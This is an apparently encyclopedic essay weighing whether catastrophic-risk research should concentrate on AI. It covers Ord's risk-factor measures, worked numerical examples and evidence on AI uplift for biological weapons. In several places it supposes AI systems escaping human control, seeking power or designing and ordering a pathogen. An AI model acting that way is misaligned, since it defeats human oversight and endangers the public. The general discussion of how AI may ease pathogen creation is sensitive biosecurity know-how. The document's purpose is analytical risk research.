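# AI as a risk factor for other catastrophes: the case for and against concentrating catastrophic-risk research on AI

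## Catastrophic-risk research and the argument for moving it to AI

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does serious harm to people across the world, such as nuclear war or a severe pandemic. Most recent lists of such risks include artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems might one day escape human control and do great damage themselves. AI may also make other catastrophes more or less likely. A terrorist could use it to make a pathogen, and a general could come to rely on it for warning of a missile attack, but a health agency could also use it to spot an outbreak sooner. Some researchers and funders conclude that people who want to prevent nuclear wars and pandemics should now work mainly on AI. This concentration argument could affect which work foundations fund and whether some older fields can keep their researchers.

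### The risks and the terms

A global catastrophe has no fixed minimum death toll. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays by 25 experts, counted anything that could spread death and destruction worldwide, and noted that wars and plagues had done so more than once. The essays' subjects include nuclear war, biological weapons, global warming, totalitarianism and nanotechnology. Governments use shorter lists. In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of these risks over the next 30 years, and RAND (2024), a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, assessed six: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes.

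Existential risk is a narrower idea: the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The academic study of it largely began with *Existential Risks* (2002), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they would affect, including people not yet born, and by how badly each person would suffer. Existential risks lie at the far end of both scales, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) explain in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, described existential risks in *The Precipice* (2020) as those that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under either definition, people could survive an existential catastrophe, for instance in a society that collapsed and never recovered, or under a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The U.S. Code,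 however, limits existential risk to outcomes that would result in human extinction.

These distinctions affect how important AI looks. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe by any definition, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors rebuilt their societies. Someone who cares mainly about existential risk therefore has a reason to give less weight to nuclear war, and relatively more to any danger that could end humanity, than someone who counts every global catastrophe.

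Many researchers consider AI such a danger, and much of their writing starts from levels of ability that were still hypothetical when Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen surveyed it in 2022. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work, rather than at one task such as chess or translation. Superintelligence is AI whose abilities far exceed those of any person. Some theorists expect superintelligence to follow quickly after AGI. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace this expectation to the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that machines clever enough to improve themselves would keep doing so until they far surpassed human intelligence.

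Alignment is the problem of making sure that the values of such systems agree with ours. An unaligned system would pursue something else, and people might be unable to stop it. This is the best-known form of direct AI risk, in which AI systems themselves cause the catastrophe. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century at one in ten, one of the largest contributions to the total risk he described. The figure is his considered judgement, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, as there is for asteroid strikes.

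### The people who study them

Two kinds of organisation do this research. One is the broad-mandate centre, a research institute founded to study several catastrophic risks together. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was the model for many of these centres until it closed in 2024, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge continues similar work. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, does less research of its own and more grantmaking, education and policy advice. The Global Challenges Foundation in Sweden publishes a regular survey, and its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* includes chapters on AI in military decisions and on asteroids. RAND now has a division for global and emerging risks that groups AI with biological threats, climate change and competition between the great powers. Such centres study the risks together on the reasoning that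 they interact. Arnscheidt et al. (2025) make this point about pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI, which researchers often study in isolation although all three arise within one connected world system.

The specialist fields are much older. Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded the Federation of American Scientists in November 1945, for example, and its staff still track nuclear arsenals. In arms control, diplomats, physicists and lawyers negotiate limits on weapons and work out how to verify them. Biosecurity specialists try to prevent the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous organisms, and they share much of their knowledge with public-health officials who watch for new diseases.

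That same body has recently moved towards AI. Over 18 months, it ran workshops with the Future of Life Institute, attended by more than 300 people, on how AI meets nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. The resulting report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), concludes that AI is changing how global risks emerge, spread and interact. One staff member, who had started out in nuclear non-proliferation, later wrote that nuclear weapons had been at the centre of the picture at the start of the project, but that by the end AI looked like a "force multiplier" across all the existential risks. The Future of Life Institute paid for the work, though the Federation states that the views are the authors' own. The project shows that the idea has persuaded at least some specialists, but it is weaker evidence that they are right, since people who organise workshops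 on where AI meets other risks will hear mostly about those connections.

### The concentration argument

Its advocates seldom set out the whole argument in one place. It has four premises:

1. AI raises the other catastrophic risks.
2. Well-managed AI could lower them.
3. Work on AI can change both effects.
4. A unit of effort spent this way does more than one spent inside the other fields.

Therefore research on catastrophic risks should concentrate on AI.

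According to premise 1, AI is a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to without having to be the catastrophe itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* states this strongly, calling AI "uniquely capable" of combining with other technologies and amplifying their risks. It describes several ways AI could increase nuclear risk. Armed forces might build AI into the systems that control the weapons, or use it to find an enemy's hidden missiles and so make that enemy more inclined to fire first. Hackers might use AI against an arsenal, and AI-generated false reports might push a crisis towards war. For biological risk, the paper points to AI tools that help scientists identify what makes a pathogen harmful or design a new one, and to chatbots that give many more people access to hazardous information.

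Staff at the Federation of American Scientists use a formula common in national security work to show how such effects could add up. In it, risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. AI may raise all three terms by helping attackers do more, adding weak points through complex and opaque systems, and leaving defenders less time to limit the damage. Because the terms multiply, modest increases compound. If AI raised each by a fifth (an invented figure), overall risk would rise by about 73 per cent. But the formula and the list of mechanisms do not establish how large the real effects are. These could differ greatly between a pandemic and a nuclear war, or be close to nothing for a supervolcano.

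Premise 2 is the hopeful counterpart of premise 1, and the two are compatible because the same capability can often be used to help or to harm. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who wants to repair them and the criminal who wants to exploit them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, who write about how AI adds to existential risk, grant that responsible use of it could help people plan and coordinate their response to the same dangers, but they leave open which effect will be stronger.

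The third premise concerns whether researchers can change AI's course. AI might affect every risk on the list and still be a poor thing to work on if commercial and military competition fixed its course whatever researchers did. Supporters answer that the course is still open for now, which is one of the reasons that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, gives in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. The phrase "work on AI" covers two activities. General AI work, which includes alignment research, aims to make AI safe and well governed without focusing on any other particular risk. Intersection work deals with one point where AI meets another risk, such as the use of AI in nuclear command systems. Someone could believe that only one of these does much to reduce the other risks.

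Premise 4 does not follow from the other premises. It compares work on AI with field work, which is work within an established risk field, whether or not AI is involved. Suppose that AI raised the risk of a pandemic by a third, and that researchers could undo the whole increase at some cost. Spending the same money on better vaccines and ventilation might still cut the risk by half. The first three premises would then be true and the conclusion false for pandemics. An advocate of concentration therefore needs evidence about what field work achieves as well as evidence about AI.

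### Direct AI risk as a separate argument

A simpler argument leads to much the same advice. If the largest catastrophic risk is that AI systems themselves will destroy or disempower humanity, then people should work on preventing that. Nuclear war and pandemics matter to this argument only as smaller risks that compete for attention. Ord's one-in-ten estimate is the kind of evidence that supports the argument, and it would do so equally well if AI had no effect on any other risk.

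Someone can accept either argument without the other. A biologist might think that AI will always remain a tool under human control, but fear that it will soon teach amateurs to culture dangerous viruses. She would reject the direct-risk argument and accept premise 1, at least for her own field. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue for a position close to hers. They describe causal routes to existential catastrophe that require only present or near-term AI, though they do not deny the danger from AGI. One such route is an AI race between powerful states, which could raise the chance of armed conflict and draw money and attention away from other dangers. Another person might accept Ord's estimate but doubt that AI makes much difference to whether governments launch nuclear weapons. He would fund alignment research, but would see no reason for arms-control specialists to recast their subject in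 terms of AI.

The Federation's staff describe three broad views of AI's future, which help explain why these positions differ. People who hold the "mirage" view think that promoters have oversold AI and that it may distract policymakers, so they will doubt both arguments. Those who see AI as a "normal technology", powerful but manageable as electricity was, can accept premise 1 because they think it will put dangerous capabilities in more hands, without expecting any machine to seize control. Only the third view, that AI systems may become powerful actors in their own right, leads naturally to the direct-risk argument. The Federation's report relies mostly on the second and third views.

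The practical advice differs too. Someone worried about direct risk will want better methods for controlling advanced systems. The biologist may care more about who can use an AI model trained on viral genomes, because even a perfectly aligned system that did whatever its user asked would help a terrorist.

### Yudkowsky's early version

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection, contains an early form of the concentration argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drafted it in 2006, when he could find no major works on the subject to cite. He argued that advanced AI should arrive before molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules. He reasoned that safe AI would help people manage nanotechnology,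 whereas nanotechnology would not help make AI safe and might make unsafe AI easier to build by providing vast computing power. He thought AI should also come before any other dangerous technology that made AI neither easier nor harder to develop. This is a very strong form of premise 2, in which success with AI helps with nearly every other problem. However, the argument is about the order in which technologies arrive, so it gives little support to premise 4.

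Yudkowsky also held the direct-risk view. He saw smarter-than-human intelligence as the way out of humanity's most dangerous period, but also as "probably the single most dangerous risk we face". He did not want a rush of money into the subject. He predicted that if a large foundation offered a hundred million dollars for research on safe AI, a thousand scientists would at once rewrite their grant proposals to seem relevant, and the field would fill with false solutions.

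### The opposing reply

Opponents of concentration reply that it would turn the other fields into branches of AI research, where problems get attention only if they are connected to AI. They add that a general move to AI would waste knowledge that only the specialists in those fields have.

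## What a risk factor is and how to calculate its share of a risk

Whether an arms control specialist should move to AI depends partly on how much AI adds to the risk of nuclear war, so both sides of the dispute need a way to measure such additions. Ord proposed one in *The Precipice*. He defined an existential risk factor as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, and an existential security factor as anything that lowers it (as given in the EA Forum entry *Existential risk factor*). The same reasoning works for global catastrophes from which people would recover.

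Ord's standard example is great-power war, meaning war between any of the world's most powerful countries or blocs, and he repeats it in *The Precipice Revisited*, a later update to the book. Even the threat of such a war can be dangerous. Ord told Andy Fitch, in an interview about the book, that scientists developed the atomic bomb during a great-power war, and that friction between the great powers later drove the nuclear escalation of the Cold War. Researchers who sort risks into separate categories, such as asteroids, pandemics and AI, have no obvious place for great-power conflict. They tend to count an asteroid specialist as working on existential risk, but not a diplomat who tries to calm relations between China and the United States.

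### Measuring a factor's contribution

Ord's measure compares the total risk in the world as it is with the total risk if the factor stood at its lowest possible level:

contribution of a factor = R(today) − R(lowest)

Epidemiologists ask much the same thing when they estimate how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 podcast interview, Ord imagined a button that would rule out great-power war for the next century. Pressing it would also lead governments to cooperate more and build fewer weapons, and the measure includes those effects. He guessed that the button would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. He put the total at one in six, so by his estimates great-power war contributes about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points, which is far more than the whole risk from asteroids. The two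 can be compared because he measures risks and risk factors in the same unit.

These numbers are judgements, like Ord's one-in-ten estimate for unaligned AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning in *The Precipice* that his estimates should convey only the right order of magnitude.

A factor that multiplies a tiny risk adds little to the total risk. Ord put the existential risk from natural pandemics at about one in 10,000 over the century. If extreme climate change had a one-in-20 chance of happening and made those pandemics ten times as dangerous, it would add less than 0.005 percentage points. A much milder effect on a bigger risk would add more. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30, and if the strain of climate change on governments had raised that figure by a tenth, it would account for about 0.3 percentage points. To know where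 AI matters most as a risk factor, one needs the size of each risk as well as the proportion by which AI raises it.

Contributions can also add up to more than the whole risk. Imagine that nuclear war poses a risk of 3 percentage points, and that 1 of those points arises because commanders might trust a false warning from an AI system during a confrontation between great powers. Removing AI would lower the risk by 1 point. Removing the hostility between the powers might lower it by 2.5, including the same 1 point, because the false warning would do no harm without a confrontation. The two contributions add up to 3.5 points, though the total risk is only 3. Each figure is correct if only that factor is removed, but as Ord told 80,000 Hours, removing the second factor then lowers the risk by less than its own figure. So other causes can contribute as much as AI even when AI's contribution is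 large, and showing that AI accounts for half of a risk does not show that half the work on that risk should concern AI.

AI can also affect one risk factor through another. Ord suggested to Fitch that mass unemployment could be a risk factor if machines replaced much human labour. Distressed countries might turn to radical policies, as some did in the twentieth century, and have less capacity to deal with other dangers. An estimate of AI's contribution to nuclear risk that covered only military software would leave out this effect.

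Ord himself called the concept "a dangerous observation". Better education probably lowers existential risk a little, and so might many other things people already value. If that were reason enough to work on them, people who care about catastrophes might spread across popular causes and abandon the narrow, neglected problems where they could do more. He added that a factor can be very large and still offer a poor opportunity, because almost everything affects it and one more person's contribution is tiny. The course of AI may fit that description, since many companies and governments are trying to steer it. An advocate of concentration would reply that far fewer people work specifically on making AI safe.

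### An AI system that kills with a pathogen

Suppose an AI system escapes human control, designs a virus and pays a laboratory to make it. This is a biological risk if we classify catastrophes by what kills people, and a direct AI risk if we classify them by who started them. If a terrorist designed the same virus with a chatbot's help, more people would call it biological, although AI might have contributed just as much to the design. Ord classifies such cases as biological in *The Precipice Revisited*, where he discusses chatbots that help bioterrorists under pandemics and reserves the part on AI for the systems themselves and the companies racing to build them.

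*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay entered in a 2023 AI contest held by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, assumes that AGI arrives by 2070 and estimates a 5.7 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control over an AI system. It estimates a 6.0 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe to which AI contributes in other ways, such as by worsening a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Because the two figures are so close, it recommends that Open Philanthropy also look into safeguards against wars and pandemics worsened by AI.

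To avoid overlap between categories, the essay counts every mixed case as loss of control. Its example is an AI system that seeks power, damages people's ability to reason together and so brings about a nuclear war. If a fifth of the 5.7 points came from cases like this (an invented fraction), counting them by weapon instead would change the split from 5.7 and 6.0 to about 4.6 and 7.1. The rule is therefore cautious, because it weakens the case for the essay's own recommendation. The starting total is less secure. It comes partly from users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who gave a 46 per cent chance that any global catastrophe would be due to a failure of AI, and that answer also depends on where the line between AI and other causes is drawn. The essay acknowledges that many of its inputs are guesses and that ranges would have been better than single figures in places.

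Some effective altruists argue that nearly all paths from AI to human extinction run through another catastrophe, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or a collapse of food production, because an AI system must kill people by some physical means. They infer that spending on pandemic defences also protects people if attempts to make AI safe fail. That protection is weaker, however, if a hostile system could switch to another method when one is blocked. A terrorist group with a single plan could not switch, so better pandemic defences probably protect people more reliably against human misuse of AI than against a very capable system acting for itself. The argument also leaves out existential catastrophes that people would survive, such as a permanent loss of control to AI systems.

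A risk factor's share of a risk also depends on how broadly the factor is defined. The risk from AI must be at least as large as the risk from chatbots, because AI includes chatbots, and the risk from computers must be larger still. That isn't a reason for philanthropists to fund work on computers in general, because the size of a risk doesn't show that anyone can reduce it cheaply.

One solution is to treat existential risk as a single category. A pandemic started by an AI system then counts once, and projects are judged by how much they reduce the total risk. Ord's measure suits this approach, since he regards silos as only one way of dividing up the risk. A foundation could pay laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA without deciding whether it was funding AI safety or biosecurity. But institutions still use categories when they divide their budgets or publish estimates. Anyone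 who adds one organisation's figure for AI risk to another's figure for biological risk may count the same pandemic twice.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Ord's measure gives the size of AI's contribution but doesn't show how the contribution arises. The Federation of American Scientists' formula, threat × vulnerability × consequence, helps explain this. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, the Federation's briefing booklet for policymakers, defines threat as who might act, why, and what they are able to do. Vulnerability covers the places where technical systems or institutions could fail, be manipulated or be misused. Consequence is the scale, duration and wider impact of the harm.

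The booklet uses cyber attack as its example. An attacker with AI tools can survey a network and write code to exploit its flaws faster and with less money and skill, which increases the threat even if the attacker's motives stay the same. Employees who might trust a well-written fraudulent message are a vulnerability, and AI lets an attacker target thousands of them at once. The consequences can spread through connected systems to power or transport, and a government already in a crisis might mistake the disruption for the start of a war.

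Multiplying the terms implies that if any term is zero, the risk is zero. That is reasonable for deliberate attacks, which require attackers, but a laboratory accident needs no hostile intent, so an analyst has to define "threat" broadly enough to include carelessness. Multiplying also implies that doubling a term always doubles the risk. But doubling the number of would-be bioterrorists adds no danger if none of them has the skill to grow a virus, while a small gain in skill could add a lot of danger if it enables a few of them to do so.

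Multiplying the average score of each term also assumes that the terms do not move together. Suppose two situations are equally likely, with threat and vulnerability both scoring 1 in the first and 3 in the second, and consequence fixed at 1. Each of the two varying terms averages 2, so multiplying the averages gives a risk of 4. The true average is 5, because the products are 1 and 9. If high threat instead always met low vulnerability, the true average would be 3. Attackers look for weak targets, so in practice the terms probably rise together and the product of the averages understates the risk. The Federation of American Scientists sees a deeper problem with highly autonomous AI, because weak oversight, a vulnerability, could itself produce the threat. The booklet calls the framework a "common heuristic" and describes risk only as a function of the three terms, which is a more careful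 claim than the product in the Federation's longer report.

The formula still helps to show what might make up an overall figure. If AI doubled the biological threat, raised vulnerability by a fifth and made the consequences a quarter worse, expected harm would triple, because 2 × 1.2 × 1.25 = 3. If AI also helped doctors to respond, so that the consequences became a fifth milder instead, expected harm would be only about 1.9 times its original level, because 2 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 1.92. People who disagree about whether AI triples biological risk may therefore disagree about only one of the three terms.

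### A worked example

Let b be the probability of a catastrophe over some period if AI had no effect on it, and let m be the number by which AI multiplies that probability. The risk with AI is b × m, of which AI has added b × (m − 1). Dividing the addition by the whole makes b cancel out:

AI-attributable share = (m − 1) / m

The AI-attributable share is the part of a risk that would disappear if AI had no effect on it. If AI multiplies the risk by m, the share is (m − 1)/m, so a multiplier of 1.5 gives a share of a third and a multiplier of 3 gives two thirds. Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate the share of smokers' lung cancer that smoking causes, with smokers' relative risk in place of m.

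The figures in this table are invented.

| Risk | Without AI's effect (b) | Multiplier (m) | With AI | Points AI adds | AI-attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 2% | 1.5 | 3% | 1 | 33% |
| Biological catastrophe | 1% | 3 | 3% | 2 | 67% |
| Natural hazards | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0% |
| Sum | 3.1% | | 6.1% | 3 | 49% |

AI accounts for 3 of about 6.1 percentage points, nearly half. Adding the probabilities slightly overstates the chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens, which is 6.0 per cent if they are independent. The table leaves out direct AI risk, which belongs to a separate argument.

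In this example, cutting AI's effect by 20 per cent reduces total risk no more than cutting either nuclear or biological risk by 20 per cent, so the bottom row does not by itself show that AI should come first. A project that cuts AI's effect by 20 per cent everywhere lowers the nuclear multiplier from 1.5 to 1.4 and the biological one from 3 to 2.6. Nuclear risk then falls from 3 to 2.8 per cent and biological risk from 3 to 2.6, a total reduction of 0.6 percentage points. A project that cuts the whole nuclear risk by 20 per cent lowers it from 3 to 2.4 per cent, also a reduction of 0.6 points, and the same is true for biological risk. The nuclear and biological projects match the AI project because each reduces an entire risk, including the part that AI added, whereas the AI project reduces only the added part.

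The tie depends on the numbers. For equal percentage cuts, work on AI reduces total risk more than field work on a given risk only if AI adds more to all the other risks combined than that risk would be without AI. In the example, AI adds 1 point to nuclear risk, and biological risk without AI is also 1 point, so AI work and biological field work reduce total risk equally. AI work also ties with nuclear field work, because AI adds 2 points to biological risk and nuclear risk without AI is 2 points.

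The answer depends on m, sometimes in unexpected ways. In the next table, b is constant, and the last three columns show how many points each 20 per cent cut would save.

| Nuclear m | Biological m | Cut in AI's effect | Cut in nuclear risk | Cut in biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 1.1 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
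| 2 | 6 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

If AI barely raises biological risk, nuclear field work is the best use of money. If AI raises it sixfold, AI work removes twice as much risk as nuclear field work, but biological field work removes just as much as AI work, because a larger biological multiplier leaves more risk for both to remove. AI work removes more risk than either kind of field work only in the last row, where the multipliers are high for two risks at once. Strong evidence about biology alone would therefore not establish the case for concentrating on AI, because it would be an equally good reason to spend more on biosecurity.

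A multiplier below 1 means that AI is a security factor. If AI lowered nuclear risk from 2 to 1.6 per cent, m would be 0.8 and the share would be minus 25 per cent, and weakening AI's effect would raise the risk. Even a multiplier above 1 may combine help and harm. AI might double nuclear risk through one set of uses and cut it by a quarter through another, which gives a multiplier of 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 and raises the risk from 2 to 3 per cent. A project that reduced the harmful increase by a fifth without affecting the helpful uses would lower the multiplier to 1.8 × 0.75 = 1.35 and the risk to 2.7 per cent. A project that reduced AI's net effect by a fifth would lower the risk only to 2.8 per cent.

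The best choice among these risk reductions depends on their costs, which the figures above do not include. If a 20 per cent cut in AI's effect cost $300 million and the same cut in nuclear risk cost $600 million, AI work would reduce risk twice as much per dollar. If the costs were swapped, nuclear work would be the better choice. For people who cannot tell which risks are easier to reduce, Ord proposes the Principle of Proportionality, under which the world should divide its resources according to how much each risk contributes to the total. Applied mechanically to the example, this rule would give AI, nuclear and biological work almost equal amounts, although all 3 of AI's points are already counted in the other two risks.

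*A Critique of The Precipice*, written for a contest in criticising influential texts, objects that Ord assumes away important differences between risks. It notes that he gives no proof of the principle and makes little attempt to estimate how hard each risk is to reduce. It argues that effort is likely to achieve less on unaligned AI than on biological risk. Scientists understand biological risk fairly well, and the remaining obstacles are mostly engineering and regulation, while nobody has a precise account of how unaligned AI would cause a disaster. This argument gives some support to field work in biology, but it bears less on AI as a risk factor, because preventing a chatbot from explaining how to culture a virus may be much easier than aligning a superintelligence.

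The example also assumes that field work is as effective against the risk AI adds as against the rest. Vaccines stockpiled for known diseases might fail against a virus designed with AI to evade them. If a project cut only the biological risk that would exist without AI, it would save 0.2 points instead of 0.6. Cleaner indoor air would hold up better because, as Ord points out, it helps against both engineered and natural pathogens.

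The case for work on AI depends on one programme being able to weaken AI's effect on every risk. But the rules that keep a chatbot from helping a bioterrorist do nothing about how generals use warning software. If each risk needs its own programme, a 20 per cent cut in AI's effect on nuclear risk lowers that risk by only 0.2 points, and the same cut for biological risk lowers it by 0.4. A funder would then have to pay for both programmes to get the 0.6 points that made work on AI look as good as work in either field.

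## How far AI raises biological risk

Premise 1, that AI raises the other catastrophic risks, should be easiest to defend for biology. A pathogen spreads by itself, so a few people could do damage that would otherwise take an army. A lack of knowledge may stop most such people, and AI could supply that knowledge. The multiplier of 3 for biological risk in the worked example was invented, but since 2025 several groups have gathered evidence about the real multiplier.

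Chatbots could help novices reproduce a known pathogen, and could also help trained scientists in a state weapons programme or a well-funded terrorist group. Biological design tools, AI models trained on data such as protein and genome sequences, could help those scientists make something more dangerous than anything found in nature. If AI makes biology cheaper and faster, more laboratories may handle dangerous organisms, and some of them will have accidents.

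The evidence on how far AI raises biological risk comes mostly from experiments, company tests and forecasts, because past events offer little guidance. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI system has started a biological weapons project on its own or released a pathogen. Police in India investigated an alleged plot in which the suspects had asked chatbots about a toxin, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian article that draws on reporting by The Guardian.

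### Novices at the laboratory bench

Uplift is how much better a person can do something with an AI system than with other available means, such as a search engine. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured uplift, the largest public trial of its kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The tasks resembled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a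 harmless virus.

Four people with LLMs (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five people without them (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

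Results on the separate tasks hint at a modest benefit. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69 per cent of the LLM group succeeded against 55 per cent of the internet group, and the LLM group did so about six days sooner. The LLM group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Because so few participants had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks and estimated an uplift of 1.42 times on a typical task (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). They had not planned this analysis in advance, which makes it weaker evidence, but it suggests that a tenfold effect in mid-2025 was unlikely. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, draws a similar conclusion.

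A real attack would be harder than the experiment in some ways, because an attacker would also have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory and join the stages into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and use a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The effect looks much larger on computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose only from about 5 to 17 per cent, so most answers were still wrong. The models often did better alone than the novices using them, which suggests that those novices were not getting all they could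 from the models.

The trial's headline result does not show whether participants failed because they lacked manual skill or because they followed bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines their chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to separate the two. In one task, 60 members of the LLM group got as far as requesting materials, and 12 succeeded. But 31 of the 60 had made a planning choice that could not have worked, however skilled they were with the equipment. Among the other 29, 41 per cent succeeded, about twice the rate for all 60. LLMs had often given wrong advice at the planning stage, and the 2026 models tested for the paper no longer made several of the same mistakes.

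That is a reason to expect more uplift from a new trial, although better answers to old questions may not lead to more successes in the laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, puts the cost of the original at $1.9 million and says a trial on this scale took four people more than a year. It considers the cost manageable, since leading sets of biology test questions have cost similar amounts. But AI companies release new models several times a year, so even a faster trial would probably report on models they had already replaced.

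### The argument about tacit knowledge

Sceptics think much of this work concentrates on the wrong stage. To cause an epidemic, someone has to obtain materials, find a place to work, make the pathogen, keep it infectious and release it without getting caught. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for analysis of this whole chain instead of what a model knows about biology. If an attacker is likely to fail at several stages, help with one of them raises the overall chance of success only a little. Sceptics also stress tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn from practice and colleagues and that written instructions do not convey. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because watching someone work conveys more of that skill than reading does.

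Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. A novice can learn to handle basic equipment in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but say that the simplest routes to harm do not need it. In support, they cite the many people who have learned the basics, including the roughly 131,500 who took biology degrees in the United States in 2022. The trial partly supports their argument, since more than half of the novices without AI managed the cell culture task, which experts had expected to be hard.

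This reply is better evidence that biological risk is high than that AI makes it high. If hundreds of thousands of people already have the basic skills, an AI tutor teaching those skills adds proportionately few potential attackers. In the worked example, Jia and colleagues give a reason to raise b, the risk without AI's effect, more than m, the number by which AI multiplies it. AI would raise m more if it supplied the expert judgement that novices lack. Judging by the transcripts, AI often failed to do so in 2025, even at the planning stage, but newer models do it better.

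### Skilled teams and design tools

People who already have training and a laboratory can use AI's help straight away. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, says in Digi24's account that AI amplifies existing expertise rather than removing the need for it. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had blocked scientists whose work with Claude could support the development of biological weapons. The company described five cases. Wain-Hobson's commentary on that report, *Anthropic Park*, quotes the company's estimate that Claude's help to one of them, a researcher working on a pathogen with pandemic potential, had been "primarily clerical".

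In these cases, skilled people sought AI's help with dangerous research, but the cases don't establish that AI made any of them much more dangerous. Some may have had peaceful aims, since laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics. There seems to be no laboratory trial of trained scientists comparable to the one of novices.

Design tools might eventually let skilled teams go beyond known pathogens. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August that generative AI had helped compose complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked. These viruses do not infect people, and a human pathogen would be much harder to design and test, but the result shows that AI can already design a complete simple virus.

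These tools normally require expert users. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM agents, which can run software and carry out multi-step tasks, could operate them for non-experts. Many of the seven models scored around 80 per cent when asked which tool would perform a given function. They did worse when the question described a realistic research scenario, and most could not run the study's two tools with perfect consistency. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents may make the tools easier for non-experts to use. The study did not test whether anyone could turn the output into a working organism.

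### What the companies' thresholds mean

AI companies publish their own judgements of how dangerous their models are. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to the summary on the web page *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it also classified Opus 5 as CB-1.

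OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-1 is the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The company first applied this level to biology in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent. It described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the level.

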